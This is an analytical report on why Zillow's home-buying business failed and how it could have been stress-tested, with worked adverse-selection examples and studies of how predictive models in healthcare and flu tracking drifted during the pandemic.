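The speed of the boom may well have been unforeseeable. Barton said that prices had moved, in both directions, by much more than Zillow had "modeled as possible", and an executive added that the company had not thought such a market for prices or supply could occur. But the damage came from a slowdown after a boom, which is a familiar event. American house prices had fallen by roughly a quarter between 2006 and 2012. A planner in 2018 could not have been expected to predict the month in which growth would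 slow, but could have asked what would happen to the homes Zillow owned if growth slowed sharply within six months.

Zillow's executives said they had put the new, larger price errors into their model of the business rather than treat the events as freak occurrences, adjust the models and carry on, which Barton did not want to do. They concluded that the company was highly likely to put itself at risk at some point, because iBuying could be consistently profitable only at a much larger scale, and they mentioned ten or twenty times the current size. Ten times the inventory losses of late 2021 would have been at least $5.4 billion, more than the $3.2 billion Zillow had in cash and investments.

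That was in effect a stress test, run three and a half years after the first purchase. Zillow could have run the same calculation in 2018, since it needed no data from the pandemic, only a wider range of assumed price errors. The simulations it did run gave little information about errors larger than its staff considered possible. The guarantees of robust optimisation are limited in the same way, because they cover only the range of errors assumed in advance.

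One executive said that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, and that the remaining problem was how much capital it would have to raise and risk to reach the necessary size. By this account, the forecasts were too inaccurate for the business Zillow planned to become, but not necessarily useless.

### Too few people to renovate the homes

In its first public explanation, in October 2021, Zillow said it had a backlog of renovations and too little operational capacity, in an economy short of both workers and supplies. Its accounts give this some support. Third-quarter revenue from the division that contained Zillow Offers was $1.19 billion, below Zillow's forecast of about $1.45 billion, and the company attributed the shortfall mainly to limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell.

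The shortage of workers affected the whole industry, but Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, said on the company's call that it had also overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations. A company that raises its purchases faster than it can hire builders will get a backlog even in a normal labour market.

A backlog also makes the price forecast harder. Zillow needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead, and further ahead for a house that had to wait for a builder. If the surprises in each month's price change are independent and of similar size, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the time, so it is about 41% larger for a house that sells after eight months instead of four. If a surprise tends to persist, as a slowdown in price growth often does, the error grows faster.

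A delay in selling a house does not necessarily lower its resale price, and may raise it in a rising market. But the owner keeps paying interest, tax and insurance, and has more money exposed to changes in the market. Barton told investors that supply chain interruptions would lengthen holding times and so increase the company's exposure to volatile prices.

The labour shortage explains the October pause and the missing revenue quite well, but the write-down less well. Zillow said it wrote down its homes because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected them to sell for. Faster renovation would have let Zillow sell some of them sooner and spend less on holding them, but it would still have paid those prices.

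### Project Ketchup

The investors suing Zillow place much more weight on management decisions. The district court summarised their allegations in its 2024 order, which decided whether they could sue as a group but not whether the allegations were true.

According to the investors, Zillow had fallen behind rival iBuyers by late 2020 and early 2021, and it started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. It had told the market it was aiming to buy 5,000 homes a month. Before the programme, an algorithm and pricing analysts together determined the offers. The investors allege that under the programme, purchasing managers systematically added "overlays" to the algorithm's prices, raising them by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow publicly attributed the increase to strong customer demand and better pricing models, including a new version of the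 Zestimate.

The investors also explain the backlog differently. They allege that Zillow cut both the work it ordered on each home and the rates it paid contractors, that many contractors then took on less work for Zillow or refused new projects, and that unrenovated homes piled up as a result. If they are right, a general labour shortage may have made the backlog worse, but Zillow had also made itself an unattractive customer when contractors could choose whom to work for.

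An overlay of 7% would turn an algorithmic price of $400,000 into an offer of $428,000. The extra $28,000 is as large as the worst average loss that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter, so overlays could in principle account for the whole loss on a home that received the full amount. But 7% was the maximum, and it doesn't show how many homes received that much or what the average overlay was. Without overlays, some owners would have refused the lower offer, and Zillow would have avoided a loss by not buying the house. Even in 2021, Zillow said, only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one. An owner who knows about a damp cellar is more likely to accept a generous price, and the next section presents a model of this adverse selection.

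If the investors are right, part of the failure came after the prediction, when Zillow set its offers. The algorithm could have estimated a home's resale price correctly and the company could still have overpaid because a manager raised the offer. A backtest of the algorithm would not have revealed this unless it used the prices Zillow actually offered. The ways a pricing model can fail therefore include what its users do when its estimates conflict with a sales target.

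The overlays and the poor forecasts may also be connected. If the forecasts lagged behind rising prices in the spring, Zillow's offers would have been too low and owners would have rejected them. Adding a few percent would then have been a sensible correction, but once growth slowed or the model caught up, the same addition would have made the offers too high. Nothing published so far establishes that this happened, but it would reconcile Zillow's description of its forecasts with the investors' description of its offers.

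Zillow denies that it deceived anyone. When it asked the court to dismiss the case in 2022, it argued that it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" of the business "from day one", according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, a chronology of the case by the legal news service Law360. In a court filing quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*, Zillow's lawyers wrote that the new line of business "simply did not work out as the company had hoped".

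Zillow does not seem to dispute that it used overlays. It argued on appeal that it had not revealed their use until 9 and 17 November 2021, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). The argument was about when investors learned of the overlays, and it does not establish how large they were or how much they contributed to the losses.

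### The lawsuit

Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days in early November 2021. On 16 November an investor sued, claiming that Zillow and its executives had misled people who bought its shares between 5 August and 2 November about how well the business was doing. The district court allowed the case to proceed in December 2022, and in August 2024 it certified the investors as a class, which let them sue together.

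The argument over the class depended on a rule about evidence. Investors who claim fraud normally have to show that they relied on a false statement, which would require a separate inquiry for each investor. American courts can instead presume that investors relied on the market price and that the price reflected the company's public statements. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statements did not affect the price. Zillow argued, among other things, that its announcements up to 2 November had not corrected its earlier statements because they had not mentioned the overlays.

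The Ninth Circuit rejected this in September 2025. Zillow had reported progress in strengthening its pricing models, then closed the business a few months later, saying it could not forecast prices accurately. The judges considered the two statements closely enough related for the investors to proceed as a class. Zillow's explanation for the closure therefore helped the investors, although they attribute much of the trouble to management.

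Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court in June 2026, and in July the district judge scheduled a trial for September 2027. On 5 October, the Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al. v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). In refusing, the Court did not rule on which side is right.

On 28 October, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case. Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, reports that Zillow admitted no wrongdoing and expected insurance to cover about $48 million. The agreement still needed a judge's approval, and Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm representing the investors, said that class members would be able to object or opt out. If the judge approves it, there will probably be no trial, and so no findings on whether the forecasts, the labour shortage or the overlays did the most damage.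 The payment is poor evidence of this, since a company can have good reasons to settle a claim it expects to win.

### Opendoor in 2021 and 2022

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, also bought heavily during the boom, so it provides a rough comparison. In the third quarter of 2021, it reported buying about 15,000 homes, more than Zillow did, and selling about 6,000. It made a gross profit of about $200 million on revenue of $2.3 billion, but had a net loss of $57 million after overheads and other costs. Zillow's home-buying division lost $422 million before tax in the same quarter.

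Opendoor also bought rapidly in 2021 and faced the same national slowdown in price growth and the same labour shortage, but it did not have a loss like Zillow's. This counts against the idea that the market would have defeated any iBuyer. The cause must be something that differed between the companies, such as their forecasts, offers, renovation capacity, or choice of cities and kinds of home. The investors' account could explain the difference, but so could a better price model at Opendoor. Luck may also have played a part, since a company that happened to slow its purchases or lower its offers a few weeks earlier would have looked much more skilful by the end of the summer.

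Opendoor's losses came a year later. Average rates on 30-year American mortgages rose from a little over 3% at the start of 2022 to about 7% in late October. On a $300,000 loan, an increase from 3% to 7% raises the monthly payment from about $1,265 to $1,996. Many buyers could no longer afford the prices Opendoor had counted on when it made its offers. The company had reported a small net profit in the first quarter of 2022, but in the third it lost $928 million, including write-downs of $573 million on its homes. It lost about $1.4 billion for the year.

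Opendoor's good results in 2021 were therefore weak evidence that its methods could withstand a sudden change in the market. From the company's founding in 2014 until the end of 2021, average 30-year mortgage rates never went above 5%, so a model fitted to its own transactions would have had no example of a market with rates at 7%. Examples were easy to find in older data, since rates had been above 7% for most of the 1990s and much higher in the early 1980s. Opendoor could not have known when rates would rise or exactly how much, but rising rates would have been an obvious failure mode to list for a company that buys houses with borrowed money.

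The events of 2022 also make Barton's decision look better than it did at the time. He had told investors it would be naive to assume that unpredictable disruptions would not happen again, and a large one came within a year. Zillow had planned to sell most of its remaining homes by then. But Opendoor's losses do not show that Zillow had correctly identified the cause of its own. A rise in interest rates in 2022 cannot explain why Zillow overpaid in the summer of 2021, when rates were low and a larger competitor was still making a gross profit on the homes it sold.

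### How much one failure can establish

Zillow had extensive housing data, long experience of automated valuation and many simulations, yet its results went far outside the range it had planned for, first on one side and then on the other. This one case is enough to show that data, experience and simulations are not sufficient protection. It also shows that a poor forecast, slow renovations and an aggressive purchasing target can occur together and make each other worse. Listing each failure mode separately would leave out this interaction.

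One case is much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen. Zillow Offers became famous because it collapsed. A company that raised its offers by hand in the same way but sold its homes before the market slowed would have attracted no lawsuit and little attention, so the well-known cases are a biased sample. Hindsight also makes a slowdown in price growth look like the obvious thing to have tested for, when in 2018 it would have been one of many possible changes, most of which did not happen.

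The available accounts also come from people with something at stake. Executives have less to answer for if they blame an unpredictable market than if they blame their own purchasing targets. Investors seeking damages for misleading statements must identify something the company hid, so they have reason to emphasise the overlays. Either side may still be right, and some of Zillow's admissions, such as having overestimated how fast it could expand, were against its interest. But these incentives are a reason to be cautious about any neat division of the blame.

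Zillow's records of individual homes would be better evidence. For each home, an analyst would want the algorithm's price, the size of any overlay, the forecast resale price, the dates on which renovation was due and finished, and the eventual sale price. If homes without overlays also sold for much less than forecast, the error was in the forecasts. If those homes sold for about the forecast price and the losses were concentrated among homes with large overlays, the management explanation would be much more plausible. Comparing homes renovated on time with similar homes whose renovation was delayed would give a rough idea of the cost of the backlog.

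Even these comparisons could be misleading, because managers may have added the largest overlays in the cities where prices had been rising fastest, and those cities may also have slowed the most. The overlays would then look more harmful than they were, unless the analyst compared homes bought in the same city at about the same time.

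## Worked questions about cost shocks and overpayment

Zillow's records of individual homes are private, so this section uses an invented house and invented figures. Any company can work out in advance what would turn the purchase of a house into a loss. It lists the assumptions behind the expected profit, changes one at a time and recalculates, then changes several together.

### One invented house

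A company's model predicts that a house will resell for $400,000. The company buys it for $360,000, plans to spend $15,000 on renovation, and expects to own it for four months. Interest, tax, insurance and upkeep cost $2,200 a month, and selling the house costs 3% of the resale price.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Predicted resale price | $400,000 |
| Purchase | −$360,000 |
| Renovation | −$15,000 |
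| Holding, 4 months at $2,200 | −$8,800 |
| Selling, 3% of $400,000 | −$12,000 |
| **Profit** | **$4,200** |

As a formula, profit = 0.97 × resale price − purchase price − renovation − $2,200 × months held.

Costs take up $35,800 of the $40,000 between the two prices, leaving $4,200. The $40,000 margin is fairly realistic. Matvos, Buchak and colleagues (2021), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, a set of slides about real iBuyers, report that these companies resold the typical home for about 5% more than they paid and charged the seller a fee of 6–7%. Together these come to 11–12%, and the invented margin is 11% of the purchase price. The invented selling cost is somewhat low, though. The broker's fee on resale is 6% in the slides, and at that rate the invented house would lose $7,800 even if nothing went wrong.

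### Three shocks, one at a time and together

Suppose renovation costs 30% more than planned. The bill rises by $4,500, and the profit of $4,200 becomes a loss of $300.

What if the renovation stays on budget but the house sells three months late? Holding the house for three more months costs $6,600, so the company loses $2,400 even if the buyer pays the full $400,000.

Now suppose that everything happens on time and on budget, but the house sells for $388,000, 3% below the prediction. The lower price saves the company $360 in selling costs, so it is $11,640 worse off than planned, which leaves it with a loss of $7,440. This is the smallest of the three changes in percentage terms, but it reduces profit the most because it applies to the whole value of the house.

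If all three happen to the same house, the company loses $18,540. That is more than it earns on four houses that go to plan, so one such house in every five would make the business unprofitable.

A planner who assumes the three shocks are independent may wrongly dismiss the combination as too unlikely, because one event can cause all three. In a lockdown, builders can't get to work and materials run short, so renovation costs more and takes longer. Meanwhile some buyers lose their jobs and others can't view houses, so the finished house takes longer to sell and attracts lower offers. Suppose each shock has a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If the three were independent, they would coincide with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But if an event that causes all three has a 5% chance of happening in a year, the probability that they coincide is at least 5%, fifty times the figure for independent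 shocks.

The shocks can also cause one another. If prices are falling by 1% a month, a house that sells three months late also sells for about 3% less. A company with a large loan to repay may cut its asking prices to raise cash.

Other events hurt some lines of the budget and help others. A housing boom can make builders scarce and expensive while raising resale prices. With the same 30% cost increase and three-month delay, but a resale price 3% above the prediction, the profit on the invented house is $4,740, slightly more than planned. Starting from an event and working out its effect on each line of the budget is therefore better than adding up the worst case for every line.

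### The reverse stress test

The calculations so far needed someone to choose the size of each shock. A reverse stress test starts from the result the company wants to avoid and works back to the shocks that would produce it. The invented house's profit disappears if any one of these happens:

- Renovation costs rise by 28% ($4,200 ÷ $15,000).
- The house sells 1.9 months late ($4,200 ÷ $2,200).
- The resale price is 1.1% below the prediction ($4,200 ÷ $388,000, since each 1% of the price is worth $3,880 after selling costs).

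The third limit is the most worrying. It amounts to about $4,300 on a $400,000 house, and a buyer could easily negotiate that much off the price.

Smaller shocks can together eliminate the profit, even if few managers would think of any of them as a shock. The profit is gone when the shocks' sizes, each as a fraction of its limit, add up to 1. For example, a renovation 10% over budget, a sale half a month late and a price 0.4% below the prediction add up to 0.99 and leave a profit of $48.

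The rule assumes that the shocks don't affect each other. If prices fall by 1% for each month of delay, each month costs the company $2,200 in holding costs and $3,880 in lost resale value. The profit is then gone after about three weeks instead of 1.9 months.

A company can survive losing the profit on a house. But suppose it owns 500 such houses and would fail if it lost more than $5 million, or $10,000 a house. To reach that limit, the profit on each house would have to fall by $14,200, which would take a 95% rise in renovation costs, a delay of six and a half months, or a price 3.7% below the prediction. The first two are hard to imagine happening to 500 houses at once, but a national fall in prices could easily cause the third. The combination of three moderate shocks would also ruin the company, costing it $9.3 million.

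With these figures, a planner can look for any event that could make 500 houses sell for 3.7% less than predicted. A later section covers how to find such events.

### Overpayment by a model that is right on average

A house-buying company can also lose money when costs, timing and market prices turn out as expected. Suppose its model values three houses at $400,000 each, but they would sell for $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The model is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero. The company offers $360,000 for each house.

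Suppose the owners know what their houses would sell for, and each would give up to $40,000 to avoid the work, wait and fees of an ordinary sale. The owner of the $380,000 house would lose only $20,000 by taking the company's offer and accepts, while the owner of the $420,000 house would lose $60,000 and refuses. The third owner might accept or refuse. The company can be sure of buying only the $380,000 house, which it overvalued by $20,000 and on which it loses $15,200. Economists call this adverse selection, which means that the better-informed side accepts mainly the deals that are bad for the other side.

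To calculate the effect over many houses, write e for the amount by which the model overvalues a house, as a percentage of its prediction. Suppose e follows a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of s. Informed owners accept only when e is above zero, so the average error on the houses the company buys is the average of the upper half of the curve:

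average of e, given e > 0 = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

If s is 2%, the company overvalues the houses it buys by 1.6% on average and loases about $2,000 on each. If s is 5%, it overvalues them by 4% and loses about $11,300. A backtest on all the houses sold in a city would show an average error of zero in both cases, because it would include the houses whose owners would have refused the company's offer.

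Offering less reduces the company's losses, but it also changes which owners accept. If s is 5% and the company cuts every offer by $20,000, an informed owner accepts only if the model has overvalued the house by at least $20,000. The average overvaluation on purchased houses rises from about $16,000 to about $30,500, which offsets most of the cut. The company still loses about $5,400 a house, and only 16% of owners accept, down from half. If it cuts offers by $40,000, it still loses about $1,800 a house and only about 2% of owners accept.

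Adverse selection gets worse when the market moves and the model lags behind. Suppose s is 2% and the company makes 1,000 offers in each of two years. In the first year, prices have risen and the model values houses 3% too low on average. In the second, prices have fallen and the model values houses 3% too high, so its errors average zero over the two years.

| | Model 3% too low | Model 3% too high |
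|---|---|---|
| Owners who accept | 67 | 933 |
| Average overvaluation of houses bought | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Average result per house | $800 profit | $8,500 loss |
| Total result | $53,000 profit | $7.9 million loss |

The company earns almost nothing from its low valuations, because nearly all the owners refuse to sell. It makes most of its purchases when its valuations are too high.

### When only some sellers are informed

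These calculations assume that every seller knows the true value, which is too pessimistic. Many owners have only a rough idea of what their house is worth, and some need to move quickly and will take any reasonable offer. If uninformed owners accept or refuse for reasons unrelated to the model's error, the average error on their houses is zero. The average error over all purchases is then 0.8s times the share of houses bought from informed sellers.

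| Purchases from informed sellers | Average error, s = 2% | Profit per house | Average error, s = 5% | Profit per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6% | −$2,008 | 4% | −$11,320 |
| Half | 0.8% | $1,096 | 2% | −$3,560 |
| A quarter | 0.4% | $2,648 | 1% | $320 |
| None | 0% | $4,200 | 0% | $4,200 |

With a spread of 2%, the company stays profitable until informed sellers supply 68% of its houses, but with a spread of 5% that limit falls to 27%.

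Informed owners can sell the company most of the houses it buys even if they are a small minority of the people who ask for an offer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 owners are informed and accept half their offers, while the other 800 accept 10% of theirs. The company buys 100 houses from informed owners and 80 from the rest, so 56% of its purchases come from a fifth of the owners. With s at 5%, the company loses about $4,400 a house.

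Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, said in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) that an algorithm's errors would on average "wash out" across a portfolio of "cookie-cutter" homes. This is plausible for standard houses, whose owners have little information that the model lacks, but errors that owners can detect don't cancel out, however many houses the company buys.

### How adverse selection limits real iBuyers

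Seru and three other economists had already studied this problem in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), which first circulated in December 2020, eleven months before Zillow closed its home-buying business. They used property deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, a suburban area near Atlanta. According to the July 2022 revision, iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar houses in the same postcode and quarter, and resold at a 1.6% premium.

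The economists first looked at which houses iBuyers avoided. They fitted a price formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and worked out which kinds of house it priced badly. Old houses and houses on large plots were especially hard to price. iBuyers later bought almost none of the hardest-to-price quarter of houses, even in neighbourhoods where they were active.

iBuyers also earned lower returns on the harder houses among those they did buy, relative to other owners of similar houses. Errors unrelated to sellers' decisions would make returns more variable without lowering the average, so this is better evidence of adverse selection. It isn't conclusive, because iBuyers also held these houses for longer and the returns are annual rates, which a slower sale reduces.

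Buchak and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a housing market. An owner who wants to move can list the house and sell it in about 90 days, or sell it to an iBuyer in 15 days for less. Some houses have a hidden fault. The owner knows about it and an ordinary buyer finds it by inspection, but the iBuyer has only a quick test that is sometimes wrong. The iBuyer makes the same offer for every house that passes. When more houses with hidden faults pass, it has to offer less, and more owners of sound houses refuse. Some still accept because they are in a hurry or like the convenience, so the business survives.

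To calibrate the model, the economists took some parameters from outside sources, such as a 10.9% chance that a house has a fault. They chose eleven others so that the model matched the 2018 market as closely as possible, including the iBuyers' 4.88% share of sales. The best match had a repair cost of only $1,490 and a test that was wrong 0.3% of the time. When they recalculated with a test no better than a coin toss, the iBuyers' share fell from about 5% to just above 1%.

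More careful inspection doesn't solve the problem if it delays closing. An iBuyer that kept its accuracy but took 25 days to close would have a market share below 1%, because its customers are mostly people in a hurry. One that closed in 15 days but used a test that was wrong a quarter of the time would have a share below 2%.

Tomasz Piskorski, another of the four economists, gives a more specific limit in an article for Columbia Business School. Citing a version of the paper due to appear in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Piskorski writes that iBuyers' market share can collapse once their valuations miss what a home is worth by "just above 5 percent". The 2022 revision has no such threshold because it measures accuracy by how often the test is wrong. The figure is similar to the result for the invented house, which becomes unprofitable at a 5% spread once informed sellers supply 27%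 of purchases. But the failures differ, because the iBuyer in the economists' model understands adverse selection and loses customers by lowering its offers, while the invented company doesn't change its offers and loses money.

The economists' model also connects adverse selection with cost shocks. An iBuyer's house stands empty, so a leaking roof may go unnoticed until it has done serious damage. In the calibrated model, such a problem arises after about seven weeks on average and adds $5,000 a year to the cost of holding the house. The iBuyer then cuts its asking price to sell sooner. In a slow market more houses have time to develop problems, so the iBuyer has to make lower offers, which drives away more owners of sound houses.

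Very fast markets are bad for iBuyers too. If an ordinary listing sells in about 30 days, owners have little reason to accept a discount for speed. In the model, iBuyers' share then falls close to zero, and about 80% of the houses they test, pass and buy have faults. By June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. The model therefore implied that iBuyers should buy fewer houses that summer, when Zillow was buying more.

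The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The economists chose the parameters partly to reproduce the observed fall in iBuyers' share as houses become harder to price, so matching that fall is not independent evidence for the model. The model also fits the data poorly in places. For example, 11.3% of the houses iBuyers buy in the model need repairs, compared with 5.9% in the data. One conclusion also changed between versions. In slides from November 2021, Matvos and colleagues described leaving houses empty as a small cost, but in the July 2022 revision, renting them out until they sold would raise iBuyers' share to about 14%.

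The car market also supports the general argument. In the latest revision, Buchak and colleagues point out that cars are more alike than houses, easier to price and easier to move to where the buyers are, which may explain why car dealers have long been common.

### From answers to limits

These calculations are useful only if they change how many houses the company buys. Suppose again that it can afford to lose $5 million. If all three shocks would cost it $18,540 a house, it can safely hold 269 houses, including those it has agreed to buy but doesn't own yet.

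The limit has to apply to the number of houses held, because a limit on monthly purchases fails when houses sell slowly, which is when the limit is needed. A company that buys 67 houses a month and sells each after four months holds 268. If sales take seven months and it keeps buying at the same rate, it will hold 469, and the three shocks would cost it $8.7 million.

A rise in the share of owners who accept can be an early sign that the model has started to overvalue their houses, though the sales team may take it to mean that customers like the service. The company can check by following the houses whose owners refused. If those later sell for about the predicted price while the houses it bought sell for less than predicted, sellers are probably using what they know about their houses to decide when to accept.

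The table below applies to the invented house. Another company could keep the columns, enter its own assumptions and recalculate the effects with the profit formula. The signs and limits are suggestions and depend more on judgement than the effects do.

| Assumption | Shock | Effect on profit per house | Early sign | Limit on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovation costs $15,000 | 30% more | −$4,500 | New quotes exceed the budget, or builders turn down work | Buy only if a builder has agreed a price and a start date |
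| The house sells after four months | Three months late | −$6,600 | Houses wait longer for builders or buyers | Buy no more houses each month than the company sold the month before |
| The resale price matches the prediction | 3% lower | −$11,640 | Newly agreed sales fall below predictions | Pause buying in any city where the average shortfall exceeds 1% |
| Sellers don't know when the model is wrong | Half of purchases come from informed sellers, with s = 5% | −$7,760 | More owners accept, and purchased houses sell further below prediction than refused ones | Buy only kinds of house for which s is 2% or less |
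| The first three shocks don't coincide | All three at once | −$22,740 | Two or more of the first three signs appear in the same month | Hold at most 269 houses, including signed contracts |

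## What happened to models in use during the pandemic

When the pandemic began in 2020, hospitals, power companies and shops were already relying on predictive models. Researchers later measured how much accuracy those models had lost. The losses varied widely, and some of the apparent loss came from the choice of measure.

### Google Flu Trends in 2009

An influenza pandemic had disrupted a well-known model, Google Flu Trends, eleven years earlier. Google launched it in November 2008 to use people's searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its developers took 50 million common searches and kept about 40 whose frequency had followed the official figures. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, by Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked at Google, reports that the model did about as well on a held-out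 flu season as on the seasons used to fit it, but all of those seasons were ordinary.

A new strain of flu reached the United States in spring 2009. The correlation between the model's estimates and the official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave, when the estimates were too low. Nearly half of the search volume the model used concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people now made fewer of these searches for a given amount of flu, which is a concept shift. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures closely.

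Google refitted the model that September with data from the first wave and about 160 searches, most of them more directly about flu. The new version's correlation with the first wave was 0.95, which is unsurprising because it was fitted to that wave. The second wave is a fairer test, since most of it came after the refit. The new version's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one. But *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model considerably overestimated flu in the 2012–13 season and put the peak three weeks late.

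### The veterans' risk score

The largest study of a model during COVID-19 examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates every week for more than five million people. The score estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The agency ranks veterans by this estimate, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) compared the last scores of each year from 2016 to 2020, 27.8 million observations in all, with hospitalizations and deaths over the next 90 days.

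Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But over the whole period, the score's precision (the share of veterans rated high-risk who were hospitalized or died) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that this meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

The table below uses their yearly figures. The fourth column, calculated for this report, shows what precision would have been if it had changed only in proportion to the outcome rate.

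| Scores from December | Outcome rate, all veterans | Actual precision | Precision expected from the outcome rate | Share of outcomes in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 18.7% | 18.9% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 18.4% | 18.9% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 15.7% | 15.2% | 50% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 48% |

Precision fell by 4 points, and the lower outcome rate accounts for 3.8 of them. The score always puts a tenth of veterans in the high-risk group, so when fewer veterans go into hospital or die, more of that group are false alarms, even if the ranking is as good as before. In both 2016 and 2020, the high-risk group contained about 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died.

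Most of the fall in precision also came earlier than would be expected if the pandemic had caused it. Precision dropped by 2.7 points between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so neither of their shorter comparisons includes this drop. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in late March 2020, about two weeks after the United States declared a national emergency. If hospital stays and deaths are normally spread evenly over the 90 days, the outcome rate would have fallen by only about 16% even if both had stopped completely in the last two weeks. It fell by 20%, so something else probably contributed, such as a change in how the agency recorded hospital stays.

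Precision fell by another 1.4 points between the 2019 and 2020 scores. A lower outcome rate accounts for about 0.8 points of this. The rest reflects a fall in the share of outcomes in the top tenth, from 50.2% to 48.0%, and that fall could be due to chance.

Nineteen of the model's inputs, including office visits, telephone consultations and blood test results, changed markedly over the whole period, mostly between 2019 and 2020. Kolla and colleagues refitted the model to the 2016 records without the inputs they associated with the drift, but its performance deteriorated just as much. That would be expected if a change in the outcome rate caused most of the deterioration, because removing inputs doesn't change how many veterans go into hospital.

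The lower precision still mattered to the agency. One of its quality measures is the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share looked stable, at 2.9% for the 2018 scores and 2.8% for the 2020 scores. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion of false alarms rose from 61% to 69%.

### Alerts, thresholds and missing blood tests

A change in the outcome rate can also make a model look better than it is. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that predicts which emergency patients at Southampton General Hospital in England will need to be admitted. In spring 2020, people with minor injuries stayed away, so the hospital admitted a larger share of those who came. This higher admission rate raised the model's average precision.

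But the model had become worse at ranking patients by risk. The probability that it gave a random admitted patient a higher risk than a random patient who went home fell from 0.856 to 0.826, where chance would give 0.5. With the threshold set to catch three-quarters of admissions, the model raised false alarms for a larger share of the patients who went home. A hospital that monitored only precision would have concluded that the model was improving.

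In other hospitals, the number of alerts became a problem before anyone had measured accuracy. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program from the medical records company Epic, warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted its alerts around the time of each hospital's first COVID-19 case in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). Three weeks before that case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%.

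Part of this rise came from cancelled operations, which kept healthier patients out of the hospitals. If patients without alerts had left and nothing else had changed, there would still have been 953 alerts, for 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the rise came from the 410 extra alerts a day.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but the alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. Even so, the decisions that followed them may have failed, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, which may call for different treatment, and nurses had little time to spare. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses complained about the number.

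A model for cancer patients had the opposite problem and raised too few alerts. It estimates a patient's risk of dying within 180 days, and prompts doctors to consider talking about future care if the risk is at least 10%. Before the pandemic, it missed 41% of the cases in which the patient died within that time. From June to December 2020 it missed 57.5%, although overall mortality was similar.

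Missing blood tests are a likely reason. The share of appointments with no recent tests rose from about 18% to 24%, and the share held by phone or video rose from almost none to about a quarter. In the later period, the model's average risk estimate was 1.5% for appointments with no recent tests and 14% for the others. If patients who skipped tests before 2020 were mostly those who were doing well, the model would have associated missing tests with low risk. It would then also have given a low estimate to a very ill patient who avoided the laboratory for fear of infection.

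*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) reports no marked decline in the model's overall discrimination (its ability to rank patients by risk) or calibration (the match between predicted and actual risks). Performance worsened mainly around the threshold that doctors used, so a check of overall accuracy could have missed the problem. At another cancer centre, the ranking score of a mortality model fell in late spring 2020 and rose again that summer, according to *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*.

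### Surgical deaths, and six models that held up

Some models also seem to have become worse at ranking patients. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, used records from a university hospital in Munich to predict which surgical patients would die. One of their models used boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Its ranking score was 0.951 on held-out patients from before the pandemic and 0.914 in April and May 2020, when patients were older and more were emergencies. The score recovered to 0.931 over the summer and 0.944 in the second wave, without refitting.

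Only 22 patients died in those two months, so the fall in the score is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.914 is 0.871 to 0.957, which includes the score from before the pandemic.

Andonov and colleagues also fitted a second boosted-tree model that included data from the first wave. In the following months its ranking score was 0.907, below the old model's 0.931, and a neural network retrained in the same way did much worse. They concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because the changes may be temporary. The advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data. The second boosted-tree model may also have been worse from the start, since it used less than half as many inputs as the first and scored lower on its own held-out patients (0.923 against 0.951).

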